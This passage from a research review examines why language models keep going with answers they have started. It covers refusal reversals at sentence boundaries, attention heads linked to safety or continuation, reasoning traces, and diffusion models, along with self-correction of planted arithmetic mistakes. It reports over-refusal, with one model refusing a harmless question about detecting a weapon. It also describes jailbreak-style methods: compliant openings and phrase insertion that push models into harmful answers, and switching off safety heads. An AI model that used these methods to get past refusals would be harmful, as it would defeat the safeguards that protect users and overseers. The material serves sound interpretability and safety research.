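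A model could learn this pattern from ordinary writing. People seldom stop mid-sentence to take back what they are saying, but they often begin the next sentence with "However". If the probability of a reversal is 0.1% at each token, a twenty-token sentence has about a 2% chance of containing one. If the probability is 40% at a sentence boundary, a reversal is far more likely at that one point than in the whole sentence. An average rate per token, like those used earlier to calculate how reversals add up, doesn't show this difference.

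### What happens at a sentence boundary

In the graph for the word "However", features for harmful requests combined with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops and similar marks. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model was ready to refuse once it could start a new sentence. When its responses had no punctuation, the model somewhat more often refused later or not at all, which fits that interpretation.

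Their direct test gave a more complicated result. They set the "new sentence" features to zero, either freezing the patterns of attention, which a network uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one, or letting them change in response. With the patterns frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" but still refused, starting with "I" instead. When attention could respond, the model kept complying. The sentence boundary therefore does seem to affect whether the model refuses at all, but mainly through its effect on attention.

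The graphs cannot show that effect. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes a replacement model that swaps the multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token separately, for more interpretable components. It does not replace attention, so the graphs cannot explain why the network draws information from one earlier token and not another. They also trace only active features, so they could not explain why the refusal features stayed inactive when the key word appeared.

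The 5% and 30% figures come from one prompt and can't be expected to hold for others. When the researchers changed a single word of the disguise, the model refused with high probability right after restating the request. The stages themselves may well be common.

### A refusal that had to name something

In a follow-up note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Lindsey described the reverse case. They asked the same model a harmless question about how to detect a weapon, but spelled the weapon's name in an unusual way. The model answered that it does not provide advice about creating such weapons, although the question was only about detection.

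Chen and Lindsey traced the word "creating" to two groups of features, one for the weapon and one for an assistant refusing. In their explanation, the first words, "I do not provide", commit the sentence to naming something the model would refuse, and making the weapon is an obvious candidate. When they strongly suppressed the weapon features, the model named a different forbidden activity. When they suppressed the refusal features, it ended the sentence with the detection of the weapon, the actual subject, which it doesn't normally refuse to discuss.

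So a refusing opening can shape the rest of a sentence as a compliant one does, even if the sentence then misdescribes the request. Qi and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave base models a refusing start. The note does not explain why the model began to refuse. Most of the influence on its earliest features for harmful requests came from "error nodes", the part of the computation that the replacement model fails to capture. Chen and Lindsey speculated that the odd spelling resembled disguised requests from safety training, but found no direct evidence. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

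### Recognition goes up while refusal goes down

*Any-Depth Alignment* reports that refusals become less common as a harmful answer gets longer. If models carried on mainly because they recognized the problem too late, refusals should become more common as the harm becomes plainer. Researchers started responses with harmful text of various lengths and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. On one standard set of harmful requests, 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in most of the models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. Meanwhile, the model's internal signal of harm, mentioned earlier, grew stronger.

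Fifty tokens usually contain at least one sentence boundary and often two or three. Most of these models continued past them without refusing, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's switch to refusing after its first full sentence does not reflect a general rule. A sentence boundary gives a model an opportunity to refuse, but how often it does so must depend on other things, probably including its safety training.

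The signal of harm was clear only at the start-of-turn tokens that the researchers inserted. At the last ordinary token of the response, harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart as the text grew longer. Perhaps the model assesses harm continuously but fails to act on the assessment, or perhaps it assesses harm only where training has made that useful. Only in the first case would the model continue despite having detected the harm.

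Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, tested whether a model recognizes harmful text without those special tokens. They paused a response, added the words "Note that this is", and measured the model's probability of continuing with "illegal and unethical". Even before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tended to give this phrase a higher probability after harmful text than after harmless text. The probabilities for the two kinds of text were easiest to tell apart right after the harmful content appeared, and overlapped more once the response was complete.

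Zhao and colleagues conclude that a drive for fluent continuation overrides the model's awareness of harm. Their measurements are better evidence that the model is aware of harm than that this drive overrides its awareness. The added words begin a new sentence that calls for a judgment, and a model may be able to finish that sentence correctly even if it was not close to writing it on its own. They also noticed that models sometimes append a warning after a complete harmful answer, a change of course that comes too late to prevent anything.

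### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

The Haiku study did not cover attention, but other researchers have examined it directly in smaller open models. Each layer of a network contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry different information forward from earlier tokens. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, compared runs in which a model refused a harmful request with runs in which a compliant opening led it to continue. They copied the activity of one head at a time from the compliant runs into the refusal runs, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed.

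Most heads made little difference. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the strongest effects came from heads in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The researchers then switched off each of the ten most important heads during runs with the compliant opening. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made harmful responses more common, and a continuation head if it made them rarer. For example, head 7 in layer 27 is a safety head and head 17 in layer 13 is a continuation head.

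Switching off several heads at once gave these rates of harmful responses on one of the three sets of requests.

| Heads switched off | Safety heads | Continuation heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| One | 66% | 46% | 56% |
| Two | 71% | 45% | 56% |
| Three | 75% | 44% | 58% |

The other two sets showed the same pattern at lower rates. Amplifying heads had larger effects than removing them. Amplifying three safety heads to five times their normal strength lowered the rate from 58% to 16%, and amplifying three continuation heads in the same way raised it to 92%.

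The comparison with random heads shows that the effects are specific to the chosen heads. But the table is partly circular as evidence for two kinds of head, because the researchers had sorted the heads by the effect of switching them off on the same three sets of requests. The amplification results are a better check. Removing three continuation heads still left a rate of 44%, so most of the tendency to continue must lie elsewhere in the network or be spread across many heads.

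The experiment also does not fully justify the name "continuation head." Deng and colleagues did not test whether these heads help a model continue a refusal or an ordinary paragraph. A head that supports following the user's instructions would give the same results. The outputs were only 32 tokens long and were scored by matching phrases, so any model that turned back after two or three sentences would have counted as continuing.

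The safety heads had different functions in the two models studied. In Llama, switching them off cut the share of harmful instructions that the model classified as harmful from 89% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same step left this share at 97.1%, and the researchers concluded that its safety heads carry out the refusal instead. In Llama, then, some of what looks like continuation overriding refusal may be a weaker ability to recognize harmful instructions.

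Refusing and answering can also compete before the model has written anything. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied questions that test hazardous knowledge. Models refused some of these when they had to answer in their own words, but almost never when they had to pick a lettered option. The researchers estimated what Llama-3.1-8B would output if it stopped computing at each layer. For open questions that it tended to refuse, the probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually from about layer 11. For lettered questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero.

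Switching off the ten attention heads that most favored answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 77% to about 65% and raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. The experiment used an instruction about the form of the answer and no opening, so finding that a network favors answering over refusing is not necessarily evidence of continuation bias. Evidence of that bias has to come from experiments that change the opening and keep the request the same.

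### Refusal within a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models have far more room to turn back, since they may write hundreds of words before their answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) examines where in those words the outcome is settled, using four open models. Three were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating a larger model's output: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and taught to reason about safety rules.

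For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, the models wrote five reasoning traces and then five answers to follow each trace. Another program scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If all scores are 0 or 1 and a share *p* of the answers comply, the standard deviation of the scores is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.5 when the outcome is a coin toss and zero when it is certain. In all four models the scores varied less among answers to one trace than among all answers to the prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003. By the time the reasoning ended, the answer was practically fixed.

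To find out when this happened, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the trace. They required a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across all answers, meaning the model complied about 25% to 75% of the time, and at most 0.03 within a trace. For 32 such prompts per model, they cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. This comes close to measuring *V*<sub>t</sub> directly.

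In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B the uncertainty shrank gradually over the whole trace.

First sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to very different responses. For one request about a crime, the researchers took several first sentences the Llama-based model had written and had the model continue each one 15 times. The average compliance score was 0.00 when the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit the crime, and 0.98 when it began as the model's own attempt to work out how a person might do it. With the same two sentences, the Qwen-based model, which had learned from the same teacher, scored 0.13 and 1.00.

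This is expected if the model infers who is writing from the opening. An assistant reports that someone has asked it something, while a person researching a subject states the problem as their own, and the two go on to write different things. A third sentence fits this explanation less well. It also presented the task as the model's own problem, how to teach someone the crime, but it scored 0.18 in the first model and 0.58 in the second. Either the mention of teaching made the harm more apparent, or the models had learned associations too specific to summarize.

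The model wrote these openings itself, unlike most of those in earlier experiments, so its persistence cannot be explained by the strangeness of inserted text. But the prompts were a deliberately chosen minority, and for many others the model refused regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning. The comparison between gradual and sudden commitment uses two models that differ in size as well as training. The researchers suggest that imitation may teach the form of deliberation without its function. If so, the difference comes from how each model learned to reason, since both write their reasoning from left to right.

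Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a quite different pattern inside reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's activity at each token whether the model would refuse. In several poorly safeguarded models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning and the answer begins. Better safeguarded models showed little or no fall. Switching off the roughly 3% of attention heads that suppressed refusal most brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

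Taken at face value, the model leans toward refusing for most of its reasoning and then reverses in the wrong direction by complying, which a plain tendency to carry on would not predict. But the classifier's training examples of refusal all came from harmful requests, and its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so the classifier may partly detect a harmful subject. A high score midway through the reasoning would then mean that the model is dealing with something dangerous, whether or not it is heading for a refusal.

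That would also reconcile the two studies, which both included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That model's first sentence could determine what the answer will be, even while the signal of harm stays high until the answer starts. The signal then falls at a boundary, and the turn in the Haiku study also happened at one. A model seems able to change course at boundaries, either toward compliance or away from it.

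### Models that fill in any position

Diffusion language models can write a response in a different order from the one in which it is read. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream start with a row of blanks. At each step the model predicts a token for every blank, and the decoding program keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank. In principle, the program can fill in the last word of a response first. Once it has filled in a token, though, it normally doesn't change it.

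In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a short phrase in a blank 128-token response before the model had filled in anything, and varied its position. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful requests.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, post-trained, compliant phrase | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
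| Dream, post-trained, compliant phrase | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base, refusing phrase | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base, refusing phrase | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

A phrase at the start had the largest effect, as it does in ordinary models. But a phrase three quarters of the way through still raised LLaDA's rate of unsafe responses from about 1% to nearly 30%, even though everything before it was blank. The model adapted the text on both sides to fit the phrase. Base models responded to a refusing phrase in the same way, so the effect does not depend on safety training.

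One of the examples begins with a refusal, reaches the inserted phrase, and then gives a harmful answer. The model kept each part consistent with the text near it, but the refusal and the answer contradict each other, which looks to a reader like an abrupt change of mind.

Wang and colleagues then looked at responses with no inserted phrase. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, the model's first choice for one of the first 16 positions was, at some step, a word associated with refusal. The models committed such a word in 98% and 100% of safe answers but in only 4.1% and 2.0% of these unsafe ones, where they usually filled the position with another word first. LLaDA's preference for a refusal word lasted about 21 steps before commitment in safe answers and about 7 in unsafe ones.

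One appearance at one position is enough to count toward the 98%, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The researchers also removed common words from their list by checking it against programming tasks, which may have left in some words that are common in prose. An intervention provides firmer evidence. When they changed the program to commit a refusal word that had stayed strong for three steps in a row, unsafe answers became rarer in most tests. Dream's rate of unsafe answers on the hardest set fell from 26.5% to 12.75%, though LLaDA's rose slightly on one easy set, from 1.28% to 1.60%.

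Committing a refusal word within roughly the first eight steps also made base models safer, but doing so later had little effect. Harmful content is similarly hard to remove. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined harmful responses from LLaDA and identified tokens whose internal signal of harm was above the harmless range when the model committed them. Of these tokens, 80% were still above that range after 32 more steps, and 72% were after 96.

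In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) also studied LLaDA but got a different result for the start of a response. The model often went back to refusing after a compliant start, and phrases placed in the middle did more damage. However, Xie and colleagues used agreeable phrases at the start and phrases that introduce a next step in the middle, so wording and position changed together. Wang and colleagues used one phrase throughout, which makes theirs the better test of position. The studies also used different requests and judges, which may explain why a compliant start was so much more effective in Wang and colleagues' study.

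Xie, Song and Luo also tracked the order in which LLaDA fills its blanks when no phrases are inserted. Over 32 steps, the average position of the new tokens moved almost steadily from left to right, for both harmless and harmful prompts. A diffusion model's ordinary behavior is therefore a weak test of whether writing order matters, because the model already writes nearly left to right. The experiments with inserted phrases avoid this problem, and they show that text in the middle or near the end of a response can pull the response in its direction.

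Writing from left to right is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may strengthen it by giving the first words influence over everything that follows. Diffusion models, like ordinary ones, learn from finished text, in which the parts of a passage usually agree with one another, and in their standard form they cannot take back a token. A model that could freely erase tokens it had already written would help to separate these two possible causes, because if it still completed harmful answers, the inability to delete could not be the reason.

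## Persistence and correction when the started answer is wrong

If models carry on after a wrong answer to an arithmetic question much as they do after a compliant opening, safety training can't be the cause, because it doesn't teach models to defend wrong arithmetic. Other kinds of post-training still could be. Wrong answers are also more practical to study than refusals, because researchers can check whether the model could have answered correctly.

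### False answers and the claims that support them

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues, who reported GPT-4's false factorization of 9677, wrote 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three topics: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The correct answer was yes to every prime-number question and no to all the others. No true statement could justify a wrong answer, so a model that answered wrongly could only withdraw its answer, leave it unexplained or support it with something false.

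GPT-4 began 95.67% of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.40% that way. GPT-4 was right 16.6% of the time and ChatGPT 39.87%, and whenever either was wrong, it went on to justify its answer. The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim from each justification in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67.37%. In one case, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately, it answered that Hale went to Bowdoin.

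Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The percentages may overstate what the models knew, because the right answer to the follow-up question was always no, and a model that tended to answer no would score well. But that tendency would not explain how a model could name Hale's actual college.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors, while raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. With step-by-step prompting, no errors remained on the senator questions, and error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. In one response, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then had to list a third. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a harmless question went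 wrong in a similar way, because the start of the sentence required something for the model to refuse.

These results describe models that answered immediately, but many newer models reason first. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one response with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six when they had to answer directly, while GPT-5 reached 2,176 by reasoning first. A reasoning model seldom has to guess the first word of its answer to a multi-step question. That removes a common source of the initial mistake, but it leaves open what a model does after making one.

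### The same mistake in two places

Tsui's comparison between mistakes in a model's own response and the same mistakes in the user's message addresses this. The benchmark expresses the gap as a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{mistake in the model's response})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{mistake in the user's message})}.$$

A value of zero means the model recovers equally often from the user's mistakes and from mistakes in its own response, and a value of one means it never recovers from mistakes in its own response. Dividing by the success rate for the user's mistakes adjusts for problems the model could not have solved anyway.

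The benchmark has three sets of questions. The simplest has 286 questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Another has 1,313 school math problems, with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted into the working. The hardest has 448 problems, with errors that language models made when solving them. The table shows how often, on average, the 14 non-reasoning models reached the right answer. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake.

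| Questions | Mistake in user's message | Mistake in model's response | Model's response, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School math | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder math | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. A smaller test on logic puzzles and object tracking gave a similar figure, 62.8%, so the effect is not limited to mathematics. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

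Individual models differ widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the mistakes in its own response, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with their reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. All of these models learned from vast amounts of existing text, so the rarity of retractions in text can't explain the spread by itself. Post-training probably accounts for much of it.

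Post-training teaches a model when to stop. "The answer is 3" is already a complete answer, so a model that has written it may end its response there. When the same sentence is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply and can use it to point out the error. Part of the gap on trivial questions may therefore reflect a habit of ending responses promptly, rather than a tendency to defend their content.

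### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on school math to 61.1% and 60.2%, respectively. The weights stayed the same, so the models could already revise their answers but seldom wrote the words that lead to a revision.

Correction markers, the words that often introduce a reversal, allow us to split the probability of a correction in two. If *m* is the probability that the model writes a marker on its own, then

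$$P(\text{fix}) = m\,P(\text{fix} \mid \text{marker}) + (1-m)\,P(\text{fix} \mid \text{no marker}).$$

Suppose that a model fixes 80% of mistakes after a marker and 5% without one. If it fixes 18% overall, then *m*, the share of mistakes followed by a marker, must be about 17%. Inserting "Wait" after every mistake would raise *m* to 100% and the overall rate to 80%. The models in Tsui's experiment did write fewer markers after their own mistakes than after a user's. On school math, they wrote 179.5% more markers when the mistake was in the user's message.

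We would expect this if text statistics were responsible. Writers seldom interrupt themselves with "Wait", but when they do, a revision usually follows. A model can learn both patterns, and it would then rarely write "Wait" but would revise competently after it.

The inserted "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong. Every opening in the benchmark contains a mistake, so these results can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

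Reasoning models often write correction markers such as "Wait" on their own. After a planted mistake in a school math problem, QwQ-32B began with "Wait" 72.5% of the time. The blind spot, which is how much less often a model corrects its own mistakes than a user's, is small in these models and sometimes negative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, solved school math problems slightly more often when the mistake was its own (91.6%) than when it was the user's (88.9%).

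The next table compares models that answer directly with related reasoning models. It shows their average accuracy on the three question sets when the mistake is in the model's own response.

| Model pair | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, plus "Wait" | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and its reasoning version | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
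| Qwen3-32B, two modes | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Qwen3-32B uses the same weights in both modes, so its low score without reasoning doesn't come from a general inability to correct itself. The model learned to correct its mistakes with reasoning on and largely to leave them uncorrected with it off.

### Training data and changes of speaker

Tsui concludes that post-training data causes the blind spot. The main evidence is how often seven correction markers, including "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on", appear in the examples used for imitation and preference training. In five ordinary data sets, the median example contained none and the 95th percentile was one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two collections of reasoning traces. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 such traces also reduced its blind spot.

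The counts exaggerate the contrast because they are totals per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. "But" and "However" also appear in many sentences that don't correct anything. Still, the median of zero for ordinary examples leaves little doubt that they give a model hardly any practice at correcting itself.

It is less clear that post-training created the problem. Tsui did not count markers in pretraining text, which may well have the same imbalance. Explicit corrections in pretraining text often follow a change of speaker, so a model could learn to expect them mainly after one. Tsui's comparison includes a change of speaker in only one of its two cases, so the pretraining explanation predicts the same gap.

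The two explanations also share a cause. Tsui attributes the lack of corrections in post-training data to people's preference for polished, error-free responses, and that preference also keeps corrections out of published text. Tsui also suggests that "Wait" may work through associations learned in pretraining. On this reading, a model learns in pretraining both how to revise and that writers rarely revise openly, and ordinary post-training does not change its expectation that open revision is rare.

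*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that whether a model corrects a mistake depends mainly on the role the mistake appears in, that is, who appears to be speaking, and that "Wait" is incidental. It also argues that a model can still revise the content of its own reasoning but can't readily comment on that reasoning as something separate.

An experiment on models' internal activity supports the idea that how a model treats a mistake depends heavily on whether the mistake is in its own response or the user's message. Tsui recorded the network's activity at the last token of each mistake and calculated the average difference between the model's own mistakes and the user's. Subtracting this difference while a model processed a mistake in its own response made it treat the mistake more like the user's. With a moderate-strength subtraction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school math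 rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the mistake was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4%, and to 60.8% at a higher strength.

The adjustment came from school math problems but also worked on the harder ones, raising Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to 13.4%. At the highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker for the start of an assistant's turn before it corrected the mistake. Similarly, in the *Any-Depth Alignment* experiments, inserting the same kind of marker halfway through a harmful answer led models to refuse. In both cases, the correction came at the apparent start of a new turn.

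"Wait" barely moved the network's activity in this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to prompt a correction. Tsui limits the conclusion to conversational role because the mistake's role and position change together in the benchmark. The results don't distinguish a model's reluctance to correct itself from a habit of making corrections at the start of a turn.

### Mistakes the models made themselves

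Planted mistakes may differ from those that models make on their own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that models trained to correct planted errors were much worse at correcting their own. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

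This range is a lower bound on the share of uncorrected errors that a model had the knowledge to fix. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix most of the remaining errors. The blind spot formula is uninformative here because the sample contains only errors that the models failed to correct, so it always gives 100%.

Zhang and colleagues' figures of 67% and 87% also concern models' own errors but are far higher. Their follow-up question asked whether one particular claim was true, whereas Tsui showed the model a whole faulty solution and required the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues also designed their questions so that the false claims would be easy to check. Continuation bias probably explains a large share of the errors when the model needs a false claim to support a wrong first word, and a much smaller share when the problem is too hard for the model.

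That share may also depend on how capable the model is. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did, and proposed that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. If so, a capable model could correct few of its errors because it no longer makes the easy ones, even if its bias toward the answer it started is no stronger.

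### A theory of the blind spot that does not hold up

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* offers a different explanation, in which mistakes grow as a model writes from left to right. The theory represents a mistake as a small disturbance δ₀ in the network's internal state. If *J*ₜ describes how a small change in the state at one step affects the state at the next, the disturbance after *T* steps is

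$$\delta_T = F\,\delta_0, \qquad F = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1.$$

The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *F*. If we apply *F* repeatedly, disturbances die out when ρ is below one, and some grow when ρ is above one. A model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least one, according to the paper's central theorem.

The proof treats a user's mistake as a token and the model's own mistake as a disturbance without a token. In Tsui's benchmark, both mistakes consist of the same tokens and only the surrounding role markers differ, so the theory relies on a distinction that the experiment doesn't contain. The proof also conflates the sequence of layers with the sequence of tokens. In these models, the internal state passes from layer to layer at one token position, while later positions draw on earlier ones through attention and through the tokens already written.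 The proof's single chain, in which each step leads only to the next, omits much of this.

A further theorem is supposed to explain "Wait". It gives each correction marker a strength κ between zero and one, and holds that the marker works if and only if

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

When ρ is above one, the right-hand side is negative, so every marker, and even a comma, should work. When ρ is below one, the threshold is positive, but then there is no blind spot to remove under the theory. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is one or more. Its example of "Wait" uses a ρ of 0.95, although the two ordinary models measured in the paper had values of 1.22 and 1.31.

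The proof also reverses the inequality. It requires the marker to bring the largest eigenvalue below one, which gives

$$\rho + \kappa(1+\rho) < 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \kappa < \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

This calculation implies that a marker works only if it is weak enough, but the theorem requires it to be strong enough. The explanation that follows in the proof doesn't justify the change from "weak" to "strong".

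The experiments provide little evidence for the theory. The paper reports values of ρ above one for two ordinary text models and below one for two reasoning models, but many differences between the two kinds of model could produce this pattern. It also gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for these four models before any correction. That figure is Tsui's average for 14 models, while the paper's own figures for its four (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%.

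### Correction during pretraining

All the models in Tsui's main comparison had been through post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining. Shah, Rushton and colleagues at the company Essential AI tested that effect directly in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points during pretraining. They tested 40 checkpoints across three model sizes on six sets of questions about mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

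For each question, the researchers gave the checkpoint reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and let it continue. In one condition, another model had planted the mistakes, for example by changing a number or leaving out a step. In the other, the reasoning was the checkpoint's own failed attempt. The researchers also used a language model to detect explicit reflection, meaning text that openly identified a mistake. The correlations in the table are with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

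| Measure | Planted mistakes | Own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of checkpoint and question set with at least one correction | 231 of 240 | 154 of 240 |
| Correlation of right answers with pretraining | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of explicit reflection with pretraining | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.88 |

Checkpoints with more pretraining gave more correct answers on every dataset when the mistakes were planted. When the mistakes were their own, later checkpoints were more likely to say that something was wrong, but often not much more likely to correct it.

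The comparison is biased toward low correction rates on the models' own mistakes. The researchers wanted to test every checkpoint on the same questions, so they kept only those that all checkpoints of a given size had answered wrongly. This left between 50 and 113 questions from one school math set, compared with 8,223 planted mistakes. Even the most heavily trained checkpoint had failed the remaining questions on its first attempt, so a low correction rate on them is weak evidence that models tend to leave their own mistakes uncorrected when they could fix them.

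On the same school math set, the researchers also compared "Wait," with no added words at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Checkpoints improved with pretraining even when nothing prompted them to look for a mistake. Accuracy after "Wait," closely followed the formula

$$A_{\text{Wait}} = e\,A_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\,A_{\text{none}},$$

where *e* is the rate of explicit reflection after "Wait,". *A*<sub>mistake</sub> is the accuracy after the open admission, and *A*<sub>none</sub> is the rate of right answers without added words or explicit reflection. With invented values of 60% and 15% for these two accuracies, raising *e* from 20% to 60% would raise accuracy from 24% to 42%. "Wait," therefore seems to help to the extent that a model treats it as the start of an admission, and models did so more often after more pretraining.

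These results show that self-correction can appear before reinforcement learning. They also count against a strong form of the argument from text statistics, which holds that getting better at predicting human text only makes a model less likely to correct mistakes. Shah and colleagues were surprised to find so much explicit reflection in models trained on ordinary web text. Gandhi and colleagues had found little backtracking in mathematical web pages, but a small amount spread over trillions of tokens may be enough to teach a model how to backtrack.

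The same experiments still show the tendency to continue. Shah and colleagues paired faulty reasoning with two final answers, a wrong one that followed from it and the right one, which contradicted it. They compared how probable the two versions were under each checkpoint using perplexity, a loss-based measure that is lower for more probable text. Across the checkpoints, the wrong answer was generally the more probable ending. The gap narrowed over pretraining and almost disappeared in some checkpoints of the largest model, but it never reversed.

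This is consistent with the prediction that base models should show continuation bias, but it doesn't prove it, because the comparison doesn't include which answers the same checkpoints favor without the faulty reasoning. A checkpoint that couldn't solve the problem might have favored the wrong answer anyway. The narrowing gap is similarly ambiguous, because later checkpoints are also better at mathematics and so more likely to favor the right answer.

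Base models have not learned the chat format that Tsui's comparison relies on, so nobody can run exactly the same test on them. A researcher could instead give a base model a forum post that contains a mistake, and vary whether the next lines come from the same user or another one. If corrections were much more common in the other user's lines, the blind spot would come at least partly from pretraining text.

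We can infer little about refusals from this. A wrong sum conflicts with facts the model has learned, but a harmful answer may be entirely accurate, and then better knowledge of the subject would not by itself make the model more likely to stop.

### Mistakes in long tasks

Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, and found that planting errors in a model's earlier answers made its later ones less accurate. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The later errors were therefore new ones rather than the old error carried forward.

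Long conversations can also reduce accuracy by themselves, so Sinha and colleagues gave models an error-free history. Models with more than 200 billion weights, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. Length alone therefore can't explain why planted errors made these models less accurate, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning ties later errors to earlier ones less closely than the continuation bias in Zhang and colleagues' experiment does. A model that has said a prime number isn't prime needs a false factorization to support that answer, but a model that has gotten a total wrong can still do the next addition correctly without contradicting itself.

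Asking non-reasoning models to write out their steps did not remove self-conditioning. Telling models to check their previous total at each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text used up the context window. Qwen3's reasoning models gained little from checking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. The reasoning models that resisted self-conditioning did not refer back to their earlier answers in their traces, which supports the explanation that they ignored those answers.

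More realistic tasks often involve agents, which are models that use tools to take a series of actions. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because they count any run in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that most evidence of this kind is observational. A hard task can cause both early and later mistakes without the early ones causing the later ones. Experiments that plant errors avoid this problem.

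The same paper models a long task with three rates. A mistake occurs with one probability, an agent that has made a mistake recovers at each step with probability *r*, and the mistake turns into a failure with probability *b*. If recovery and failure are the only ways out, the chance of recovering first is

$$\frac{r}{r+b}.$$

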